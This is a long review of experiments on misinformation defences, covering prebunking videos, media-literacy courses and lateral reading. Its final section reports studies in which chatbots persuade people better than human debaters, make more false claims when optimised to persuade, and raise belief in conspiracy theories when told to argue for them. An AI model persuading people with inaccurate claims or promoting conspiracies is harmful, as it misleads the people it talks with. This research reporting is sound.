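This result is much weaker evidence against the video than the sample size suggests. For privacy reasons, Twitter sent the advertisements to only about 30 percent of the listed accounts and made up the rest with similar users. Only about a quarter of the users it targeted saw the video, so at most 7.5 percent of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had watched it, and nobody knew which ones. The researchers could also get significant results in either direction, depending on which period they compared before and after the campaign, from an hour to several days. A field study that reports success for one such period deserves suspicion unless the researchers chose the period in advance.

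There are also general reasons to expect little change in sharing. The video can only affect people who share misinformation by mistake. Some of them will skip the advertisement or forget it before they see a false story, and others would not have shared that story anyway. The remaining people may be too few for a study to detect a change.

Experiments with imitation social media feeds avoid Twitter's targeting problem, but their results conflict. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain. An inoculation lesson reduced their engagement with the posts more than labels marking posts as false did. Wang and colleagues tested lessons on emotional language and emotional manipulation and found only limited benefits.

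### Jigsaw's campaigns in Europe

Google's Jigsaw ran a prebunking campaign in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in the autumn of 2022, before there was evidence about how such videos affect behaviour. The campaign concerned refugees from the war in Ukraine. Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos countering two claims, that refugees were to blame for the rising cost of living and that they were violent. The campaign was partly issue-based, because the videos answered these claims as well as showing how scapegoating and fearmongering work. Within two weeks the videos had reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks. Jigsaw wrote that a survey had found viewers better at spotting the tactics, but gave no figure.

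Google announced a German campaign the following February (Klepper, 2023, *This is a good news story*). It started in June 2023 with six German partners. One partner, klicksafe, wrote in *Don't be manipulated* that the videos would run on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. They would cover fearmongering, taking material out of context, and "whataboutism", which means answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults. This time the makers avoided the war, energy prices and COVID-19, for fear of deepening divisions. That made the lessons less likely to offend, but viewers had to work out for themselves how to apply them to the subjects on which they were most likely to be misled. The videos had more than 42 million views, though many people probably saw more than one.

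The largest campaign came before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, which ran it with Google, reports in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* that the videos reached over 120 million people in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland. Three 50-second cartoons followed a detective who looked for signs of scapegoating, discrediting and material taken out of context. None mentioned the elections. The campaign was for people aged 45 and over, who vote more than younger people and whom school courses don't reach. Germany, France and Italy also had 20-second versions that viewers could not skip.

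YouTube again asked viewers one question, this time within 48 hours, in a survey of 304,565 people. Those who had seen a video did 1.53 percent better than the control groups, or about one more correct answer for every 65 people. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had none in Poland. Moonshot estimates from the average that the videos left 1.5 million voters better prepared. This assumes that the gain among those surveyed held for nearly everyone the advertisements reached.

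The gain is about a third of the American one. The older audience may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that unskippable ads also reach people with no interest in the lesson. If so, the European figure is a better estimate of what a mass campaign achieves.

A survey experiment followed in September 2024, with 19,735 participants aged 45 and over (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*). According to Moonshot, all three videos helped people tell manipulative content from neutral content across the countries combined. Moonshot then divided the laboratory gains by six, to allow for the distractions of ordinary browsing, and got 1.61 percent. That is close to 1.53 percent, but some agreement was to be expected, because Moonshot justified dividing by six partly by pointing to earlier prebunking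 videos, whose effects had shrunk by a factor of five or six outside the laboratory.

### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

Instagram users scroll quickly and have little patience for a 50-second cartoon. In February 2025, van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It warned them about emotional manipulation, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example.

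Instagram does not let advertisers assign people to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months. People born in April, July or October were the control group and did not get the advertisement. This was a clever substitute for randomisation because birth month is unrelated to skill at spotting manipulation. But the researchers then limited the treated group to the 45,285 people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12 percent of those it reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. People who keep watching a lesson on manipulation probably differ from people who scroll past, so the comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the video.

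Between one and ten days later, both groups saw a poll with a headline and two possible answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. Each group gave 403 responses. The correct answer was fearmongering, which 60 percent of the treated group chose, compared with 38 percent of the control group. This gap of 21 percentage points is several times what the same kind of lesson achieved on YouTube. However, the control group did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the headline or the terms may have misled them. The treated group also had an obvious reason to pick fearmongering, because they had watched a video about it.

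The study's only behavioural measure was whether people clicked on a link to learn more about inoculation. The treated group clicked the link 0.31 percent of the times they saw the poll, compared with 0.11 percent for the control group. Clicking shows interest in the subject rather than resistance to manipulation, and people who had already watched half of an advertisement about it would be more likely to click anyway.

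Five months later, the researchers polled members of both groups again, and 66 percent of the treated group answered correctly, compared with 44 percent of the control group. They could not tell whether the same people had answered both times. They suggest that a lesson on one technique is easy to remember. The result is hard to reconcile with research cited in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, in which the effect of the longer emotional-language video faded within 48 hours. The gap did not shrink in five months, as one would expect if the two groups had differed from the start. The evidence can't establish whether the advertisement caused the gap. Comparing everyone assigned to see the advertisement with everyone assigned not to would have been more convincing, even if the gap had been much smaller.

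Google paid for the study. The advertisement cost $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared on a screen, or about 15 cents for each of the 49,100 times someone watched at least half of it. That is three times the price of a 30-second view on YouTube.

### Forgetting and reminders

The first long follow-ups of modern inoculation used the game Bad News. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and three colleagues tested some players at regular intervals and found that they still rated false headlines as less reliable three months later. In another experiment, they left players untested for two months, after which the effect was no longer significant. The obvious explanation is that each test had reminded players of the lesson.

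In their 2025 paper, Maertens and colleagues compared three formats in five experiments with 11,759 Americans. The first was a text that told readers that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and warned them about a misleading petition that says otherwise. The others were the game Bad News and the 30-second video on emotional language, which had worked about as well as the full-length version. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. Readers saw the text again, players played a five-minute sequel, and viewers watched one of three videos. The table shows the effect sizes, including only the best of the three video boosters.

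| Format | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster | Lost by the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant | 47% |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.44 | 60% |

Each row measures a different outcome, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. For the text, the outcome was people's estimate of scientific agreement after they saw the petition, and the lesson had just told them the answer. For the game, it was how reliable they found misleading posts, and for the video, it was how well they separated manipulative posts from neutral ones.

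The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. People forget most things in a similar pattern. There was no sign of the early rise in protection that McGuire had predicted.

The video's effect appears to be the most durable, but everyone in that experiment had taken the rating test straight after watching. In the earlier video experiments, where people took the test only once, the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks. Maertens and colleagues count the test as a kind of booster. If they are right, the 29-day figure applies to people who watched a video and then practised on ten posts, which viewers of a YouTube advertisement don't do.

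### Memory or motivation

Maertens and colleagues compared McGuire's account, in which threat motivates people to resist, with a simpler idea, that the lesson works for as long as people remember it. They measured memory with 12 questions about the lesson, and motivation by asking people how much they wanted to resist misinformation. In all five experiments, memory predicted who still resisted better than motivation did. Motivation seemed to matter mostly because motivated people remembered more.

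The booster videos were a more direct test. One had ominous music and warnings but no explanation, another repeated the explanation without the music or warnings, and a third was the original video again. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people shown the explanation video, 0.26 for those shown the warning video and 0.25 for those shown the original again. It was 0.23 with no booster, so only the explanation video made much difference.

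This is useful to anyone who has to write a reminder, but it doesn't settle the theoretical question. The threatening video didn't make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the effect of more motivation couldn't be tested. The role of memory is also unclear. Seeing the original video again improved memory quiz scores slightly more than the explanation did but barely helped people spot manipulation, so the quiz didn't fully measure what the explanation added.

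The effect of the text was 0.28 after one reading and 0.48 after two, but the difference could be due to chance. The booster for Bad News improved players' memory but did not produce a significant effect on their ratings a month later.

All of these figures come from people who returned for the follow-up surveys. In the experiment with the booster videos, 2,220 of the 5,703 people who completed the first part finished the whole study. Dropout rates across the groups were within ten percentage points of each other, so comparisons between groups are probably fair. But those who finished were 53 years old on average, compared with about 46 in the other video experiments, and people who return for three surveys about manipulation may also remember lessons about it better than most. The groups in the game experiment shrank to about 135 people each, too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

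### Recognising a technique in a new setting

Teaching people to recognise a technique is of little use if they recognise it only in the kind of post they practised on. In 2026 PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University, used videos about antisemitism to test whether the skill carries over to other kinds of posts. Its short brief, *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, describes two randomised trials with more than 6,000 American adults. PERIL evaluated its own videos, and the brief omits much that a journal article would include, such as how many people dropped out.

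In one trial, 2,394 people watched either a short video, lasting 20 or 45 seconds, or no video. The video showed how Holocaust deniers manufacture doubt by asking misleading questions about settled facts. Participants then had to spot the same technique in a post unrelated to Jews. Immediately afterwards, 72 percent of those who had watched the video spotted it, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. After two weeks the figures were 72 and 58 percent, and after four and a half weeks they were 75 and 63 percent.

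The gap between viewers and the control group narrowed from 29 points to 12 because the control group, which had seen no video, improved by 20 points. The viewers did not get worse, although PERIL describes this as an effect that fades and then levels off. The control group may have learned from taking the test repeatedly, or its weaker members may have dropped out. If practice explains the improvement, a few test questions taught the control group about two-thirds as much as the video had initially taught viewers.

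At the last test, the 57 percent of viewers who could not recall the video still did better than people who had never seen it. This doesn't contradict Maertens and colleagues, whose quiz mostly covered the content of the lesson, because people can remember what they learned after forgetting where they learned it.

The other trial, with 3,698 people, covered three more techniques. Again the test posts were unrelated to antisemitism.

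| Technique | Saw no video | Saw a video |
|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 43% | 73% |
| False causation (blaming a broad social trend on one group) | 23% | 58% |
| Collective blame (holding a whole group responsible for what some members do) | 66% | 87% |

PERIL also reports that viewers had not started calling everything manipulative, though it gives no figures for this. The effects are large for such short lessons, and they are more convincing because the test used unrelated posts rather than more antisemitic material. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the question prompted them to look for manipulation.

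The video on collective blame taught people to recognise the technique, but it also made the claim it was meant to counter, that all Jews are responsible for what the Israeli government does, seem slightly more credible. If PERIL had tested only recognition, the video would have looked like a success. The problem remained when PERIL tested the video again and when it tried a slightly different script.

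## Media-literacy courses and tips in the United States, India and Finland

Besides manipulation techniques, media-literacy teaching may cover how news organisations work, how to check a source and when to pass a story on. Governments have mostly adopted it in schools and long public programmes. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, ran 26 programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for just under $5 million, according to Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024). Researchers have mostly tested much shorter interventions, from a single tweet to an hour's training, so more is known about the effects of these than about the effects of school courses.

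### Facebook's tips

In April 2017, Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of "Tips to Spot False News". One of the ten tips was to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested the list on 4,907 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterm elections. A randomly chosen group read the tips, and everyone used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of headlines that had circulated online.

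The tips lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.20 points and that of mainstream headlines by 0.05. This widened the gap between the two by 0.15 points, a 26.5 percent improvement in discernment. The share of false headlines that people considered accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent. About three weeks later, the improvement in the gap had shrunk to 0.05 points. Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, the tips made no measurable difference to which news sites they visited.

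Guess and colleagues used the browsing records to check whether the loss of belief in mainstream news, which makes up most of what people read, outweighed the benefit. They estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9 to 64.6 percent and lower the share of stories that are dubious but believed from 6.1 to 4.9 percent. This small net gain would be even smaller on Facebook, where many users never opened the tips.

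The researchers also tested six adapted tips in India during the 2019 general election. Among 3,273 people who took the survey online, three-quarters of whom were graduates, discernment improved by about 17 percent, but the gain was no longer detectable a few weeks later. Interviewers visited another 3,744 people at home in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where only 6 percent were graduates and 11 percent used WhatsApp. The tips had no detectable effect there on belief in either false or true headlines.

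One reason may be that the rural participants had little practice at judging online headlines. Another possible reason comes from the United States, where the tips lowered ratings most for headlines that people in the control group already found implausible. The tips may therefore have worked much as an accuracy prompt does, by getting readers to use what they already knew. If so, they help people less when they know little about the news in question, and those people probably need help most.

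### Two trials in Bihar

Two trials in Bihar, India's poorest state, have since used much longer training. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested about an hour of at-home training for adults, and *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-month course for teenagers.

| | Badrinathan | Amar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
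| Participants | 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya, with their own phones and WhatsApp | 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages |
| Teaching | One home visit of 45 to 60 minutes | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Subject | Political rumours, during an election | Health misinformation |
| Control group | Advice on plastic pollution | Classes in conversational English |
| First test | Two weeks later, with 12 false and 2 true stories | In the weeks after the last class, with 4 false and 4 true stories |
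| Effect on judging stories | None on average | 0.32 standard deviations |

The home visits took place in May 2019. Much Indian misinformation consists of real photographs with false captions. In 2018, for example, pictures of victims of a chemical attack in Syria circulated as evidence of a kidnapping ring, and villagers in Meerut beat a young man they mistook for a kidnapper. Badrinathan therefore had interviewers show people how to find a photograph's origin by searching Google for the image, and how to use a fact-checking website. The interviewers also corrected four false political stories and left a leaflet with six tips.

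Two weeks later, people who had received the training were no better on average at identifying false stories. They had little room to improve, since participants overall already got 9.9 of the 12 right. For false stories that flattered the governing party, the BJP, the effect depended on whether people supported the party. Training led non-supporters to identify 0.28 more of these stories and BJP supporters to identify 0.14 fewer. This is the one-sided vigilance that Gawronski and colleagues warned about. Badrinathan notes that American studies have found little evidence of such backfiring, and that her study needs repeating outside an election.

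For the classroom trial, the researchers worked with Jeevika, a state agency that runs programmes for rural households. Jeevika offered the classes as an official course with a certificate and held them in its community libraries. Pupils first learned what misinformation is and what harm it does. They then studied biases in their own thinking and in the media, practised checking sources, and acted out a family dinner at which a child responds to a parent who has repeated a false health claim. The teachers avoided recommending particular news outlets, and no lesson dealt with political claims.

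Besides judging health stories better, the pupils became more discerning about what they would share and which sources they trusted, and less inclined to use alternative medicine for serious illnesses (0.21 standard deviations in each case). Although they were no better than the control group at defining the biases they had studied, they had apparently learned to apply the ideas. Several video trials found the reverse, with people recognising a technique but not judging headlines better.

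About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 pupils. The effect on health stories was still 0.26. The effect on political stories that had spread during the 2024 election was 0.31, although those stories were new to the survey and the course had covered only health. One parent or guardian of each pupil also took the test, and those whose children had attended the course did better on health stories by 0.27.

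The parents gained as much as their children without attending a class, which is hard to take at face value. The handouts and homework that pupils took home could explain this, but some pupils may have helped their parents with the answers during the call.

As in the studies of Bad News, the choice of true stories raises a problem. The true statements in the first survey included that smoking causes lung cancer and that washing hands prevents infections. Nearly everyone already believed these, so they were a poor test for general distrust, yet belief in them still dropped slightly. The follow-up is more reassuring because belief in true political stories was almost the same in both groups.

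### Dose, age, politics or the teacher

The most obvious difference between the two trials is the amount of teaching. Badrinathan's session lasted an hour, while pupils in the course attended three of the four classes on average, or about four and a half hours. Facebook's tips took only a few minutes and still worked in the United States, so a long course isn't necessary for an immediate effect, though it may be for a lasting one. The tips lost two-thirds of their effect in three weeks, and Badrinathan suspects that some early benefit of her session had faded by the time she measured it. The course, which reviewed earlier material in every class, lost about a fifth of its effect in four months.

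Most reviews also find that longer teaching works better. *Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) pooled 51 programmes on all kinds of media and found an average effect of d = 0.37, with more sessions working better. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis of media-literacy teaching against misinformation, combined 49 experiments with 81,155 people. It found a general benefit, and several sessions again did better than one. But Democratic Erosion, writing before the classroom results from Bihar, concluded that in poorer countries intensive programmes were not necessarily better than light ones. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the amount of teaching, because programmes with several sessions are usually taught to students in classrooms, while light ones are often given to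 adults filling in an online survey.

Politics may also explain the difference. Badrinathan's interviewers corrected political stories during an election, while party workers were visiting the same homes. The teenagers learned from health examples and later did better on political stories too, with no consistent difference between the parties. This suggests that teaching with examples that don't threaten anyone's loyalties may help, as Jigsaw's German partners also assumed. However, the researchers could not ask pupils about party, which weakens this evidence. They instead estimated each household's party by asking local leaders how different castes voted.

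Age might also matter, since most of the pupils were too young to vote and had had less time to become attached to a party. But if the parents' gains are real, adults can learn the same material, at least about health.

Some of the measured effect may come from better teachers rather than from the curriculum. Amar and colleagues did not use the staff of Bihar's public schools, where absenteeism is high. Their partner organisation chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, while a separate consultant recruited the English teachers for the control group. Families also trusted Jeevika, whose local staff reminded them about each class.

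The course cost about $4.84 per pupil, and the researchers estimate that it would cost under $1 if existing schoolteachers taught it and its development were already paid for. Nobody has tested this cheaper version, which leaves out the teachers who may have made the course work. Researchers would learn more from a trial that randomly gave some classes one session and others four, with the same teachers, than from another comparison between a course and no course.

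People who judge stories well would not necessarily resist persuasion either. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments and found that media-literacy teaching usually improved people's ability to detect misinformation but had inconsistent effects on their attitudes.

### Leaving the page

Propaganda analysis, and most prebunking since, trained people to look closely at a message. Lateral reading instead teaches people who land on an unfamiliar website to open new tabs and find out what others say about whoever runs it before spending time on the text.

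Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task used an article from the American College of Pediatricians, which has a respectable name and a professional-looking site. Readers who stayed on the site often trusted it. The fact-checkers left almost immediately and found that the College was a small group that had split from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples.

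A class using the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' seven devices might have found little to mark in that article. Its main device, if it had one, was card stacking, which is hard to detect from the text alone. Lateral reading supplies some of the missing facts, and it is closer than the seven devices to the advice in Miller's neglected ABCs to find out who the propagandist is and what he wants.

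In 2022, Wineburg and colleagues published a trial in an American city's high schools. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading in a required government course. The researchers tested 499 students with tasks on the live internet, and those who took the lessons improved more than those who did not. The researchers matched the two groups rather than assigning them randomly, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gain. The lessons totaled five hours, which is close to the teaching time in the Bihar classrooms.

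*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 (on a scale almost identical to d), and lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. Lessons that used the open internet worked better than those that didn't. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.33) to a very large positive one (1.17). The experiments measured how well people assess sources, which the lessons taught, but not whether their opinions became harder to manipulate.

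The method depends on the quality of the search results. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that people who searched online to evaluate false articles became more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned other unreliable sites. A trained reader would choose among the results more carefully, but some of them still need to be reliable. Amar and colleagues point out that during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, prominent Indian news channels broadcast video game footage as real combat.

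Lateral reading also needs a source to look up. A chatbot's answer often has no identifiable author, and knowing which company made the chatbot does little to help users judge whether a particular argument is fair. Users can still check its claims elsewhere, but only one at a time.

### Finland's curriculum

Advocates of media-literacy teaching often cite Finland. Its national core curriculum, which schools began using in 2016, includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce text, images and other media. Teachers cover it in every subject rather than in a separate course. A Finnish pupil may therefore spend years on skills that the Bihar pupils studied for a few hours.

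Finland came first in every edition of the Media Literacy Index that the Open Society Institute in Sofia published between 2017 and 2023. The index combines figures on press freedom, education, trust between people and online participation in politics, on the theory that countries with high scores are better placed to resist misinformation. It does not test whether people can judge a news story, so Finland would do well even if its schools taught nothing about the media.

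Finland's curriculum may well be good, but there is little causal evidence either way. All Finnish schools follow it, so there is no comparable group of pupils who weren't taught it. Amar and colleagues say that no earlier study had rigorously evaluated a sustained classroom programme like those adopted by Finland, Estonia and several American states, apart from a six-week course in Nigeria whose trial had serious weaknesses. They overlook Wineburg's trial, but neither that trial nor their own can show what effect ten years of Finnish schooling has.

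### Does it teach distrust?

In her 2017 essay "Did Media Literacy Backfire?", the technology researcher danah boyd argued that American schools had told pupils to question what they read and do their own research without giving them a good way to decide whom to believe. Some pupils she met had heard that Wikipedia was untrustworthy, so they relied on whatever Google listed first. On this view, someone who learns to doubt every authority may end up rejecting doctors and reporters along with propagandists. Teachers in the 1930s had the same worry about "cynical" pupils.

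This argument overstates how much schools have contributed to American distrust. New Jersey, the first state to require media-literacy lessons from kindergarten onwards, passed its law only in 2023, so relatively few of the adults who worried boyd can have taken a sustained course. Her argument is stronger as a prediction of what such courses might do if they became common.

*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) discusses the theory that people normally assume others are telling the truth. When experimenters make people suspicious of a speaker, those people catch more lies but also reject more true statements. A media-literacy lesson could plausibly have the same effect, changing people's response bias but not their discernment.

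Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether efforts to counter misinformation also make people doubt true statements in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Their 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true and two false statements. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation or media-literacy tips, either in their usual form or in a version the researchers had redesigned to cause less distrust. Most of the six versions made Americans and Poles more doubtful of true statements, while none had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

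For media literacy in particular, the results are milder than the paper's title. The usual tips on spotting fake news did not significantly increase doubt about true statements in any of the three places. In the United States they lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. The redesigned tips, which taught people to look for partisan bias, were the ones that increased doubt about true statements, by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 in Poland. That is a warning about well-meant improvements. But neither kind of tip measurably improved discernment in the United States or Poland, and when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. (Facebook's owner, Meta, helped to fund the study, as Hoes and colleagues disclosed in a later correction.)

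Other trials had mixed results. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. In the Hungarian study *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, participants still rated false political news as less accurate four weeks after the lesson, and their ratings of real news had not changed. The improvement in discernment was modest (d = 0.21) and came mainly from stories that favoured the government. In the United States, Facebook's tips slightly reduced belief in mainstream news, but this effect had disappeared by the second survey. Media-literacy teaching can therefore increase general distrust but does not always do so, and in the trials with follow-ups the distrust faded at least as fast as the benefit.

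The harm a little extra doubt does to people depends on how skeptical they already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled studies of 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people already rate true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). When they err, they are somewhat more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. For such readers, a lesson that only encourages suspicion makes the more common mistake worse. However, participants in these studies judged headlines, and people may be more trusting in conversation, including with a chatbot.

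By contrast, the Bihar pupils initially tended to believe nearly everything, true or false, and 55 percent of the control group thought that exorcism could cure a snake bite. Amar and colleagues argue that better judgement was worth some added scepticism for these pupils. They are probably right, at least for beliefs like the one about snake bites.

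## How chatbots change minds

The best-known early demonstration of AI persuasion came in 2024, when the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. Belief fell and was still lower two months later. The result was evidence against theories that people mostly reject facts that threaten their group or identity. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since applied the approach to conspiracy theories that are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

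### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved it by about 3 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

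A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that neither interaction nor tailoring the message clearly beat a generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a difference of 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

The British experiments also compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. One was post-training, which is further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

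| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Different post-training by the developer (GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Post-training open models to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

For the third row, the researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop someone who built their own persuasive chatbot.

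Personalisation made little difference, despite years of worry about political microtargeting. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions details such as age and party, but no version gained more than a point. A chatbot that knows nothing about someone in advance can still respond to what they type, which may provide most of the useful tailoring.

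Chatbots were more persuasive when told to supply information than when told to use psychological techniques. Models told to supply information moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than that simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

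When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

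Chatbots have a harder time promoting presidential candidates, probably because voters already know so much about them. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that gain remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. Scientific American reports stronger results among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In Massachusetts, the shift on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs reached double digits.

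Lin and colleagues looked for 27 strategies in the transcripts. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. The chatbots had instructions to stay factual and mostly did, but in every country those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That knowledge alone therefore did not protect them completely.

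*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found less support for the idea that facts make chatbots persuasive. In its second experiment, the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. Chatbots that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but those that urged people to act, such as by contacting a representative, were much more persuasive.

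Differences in measurement may partly explain this conflict. A chatbot can make many checkable claims without naming a source, and it may suggest contacting a representative mainly to people who have already started to agree. Still, the sharp drop for GPT-5 came from a randomised comparison, and it suggests that supplying facts is a common way for chatbots to persuade but not the only one.

### Debaters, canvassers and donations

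The same British group then compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

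| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 12.9 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans. During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance.

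The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

People barely noticed false claims, which is the most worrying result for anyone teaching discernment. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, as much as from accurate ones.

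When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also influence what people do. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

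The information strategy, which relied on facts, was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, who may need encouragement to act more than another argument.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. The theories ranged from chemtrails to the September 11 attacks, and fact-checks rated about nine in ten of them false. The table shows the change in belief on a scale of 0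 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue for | Told to argue against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

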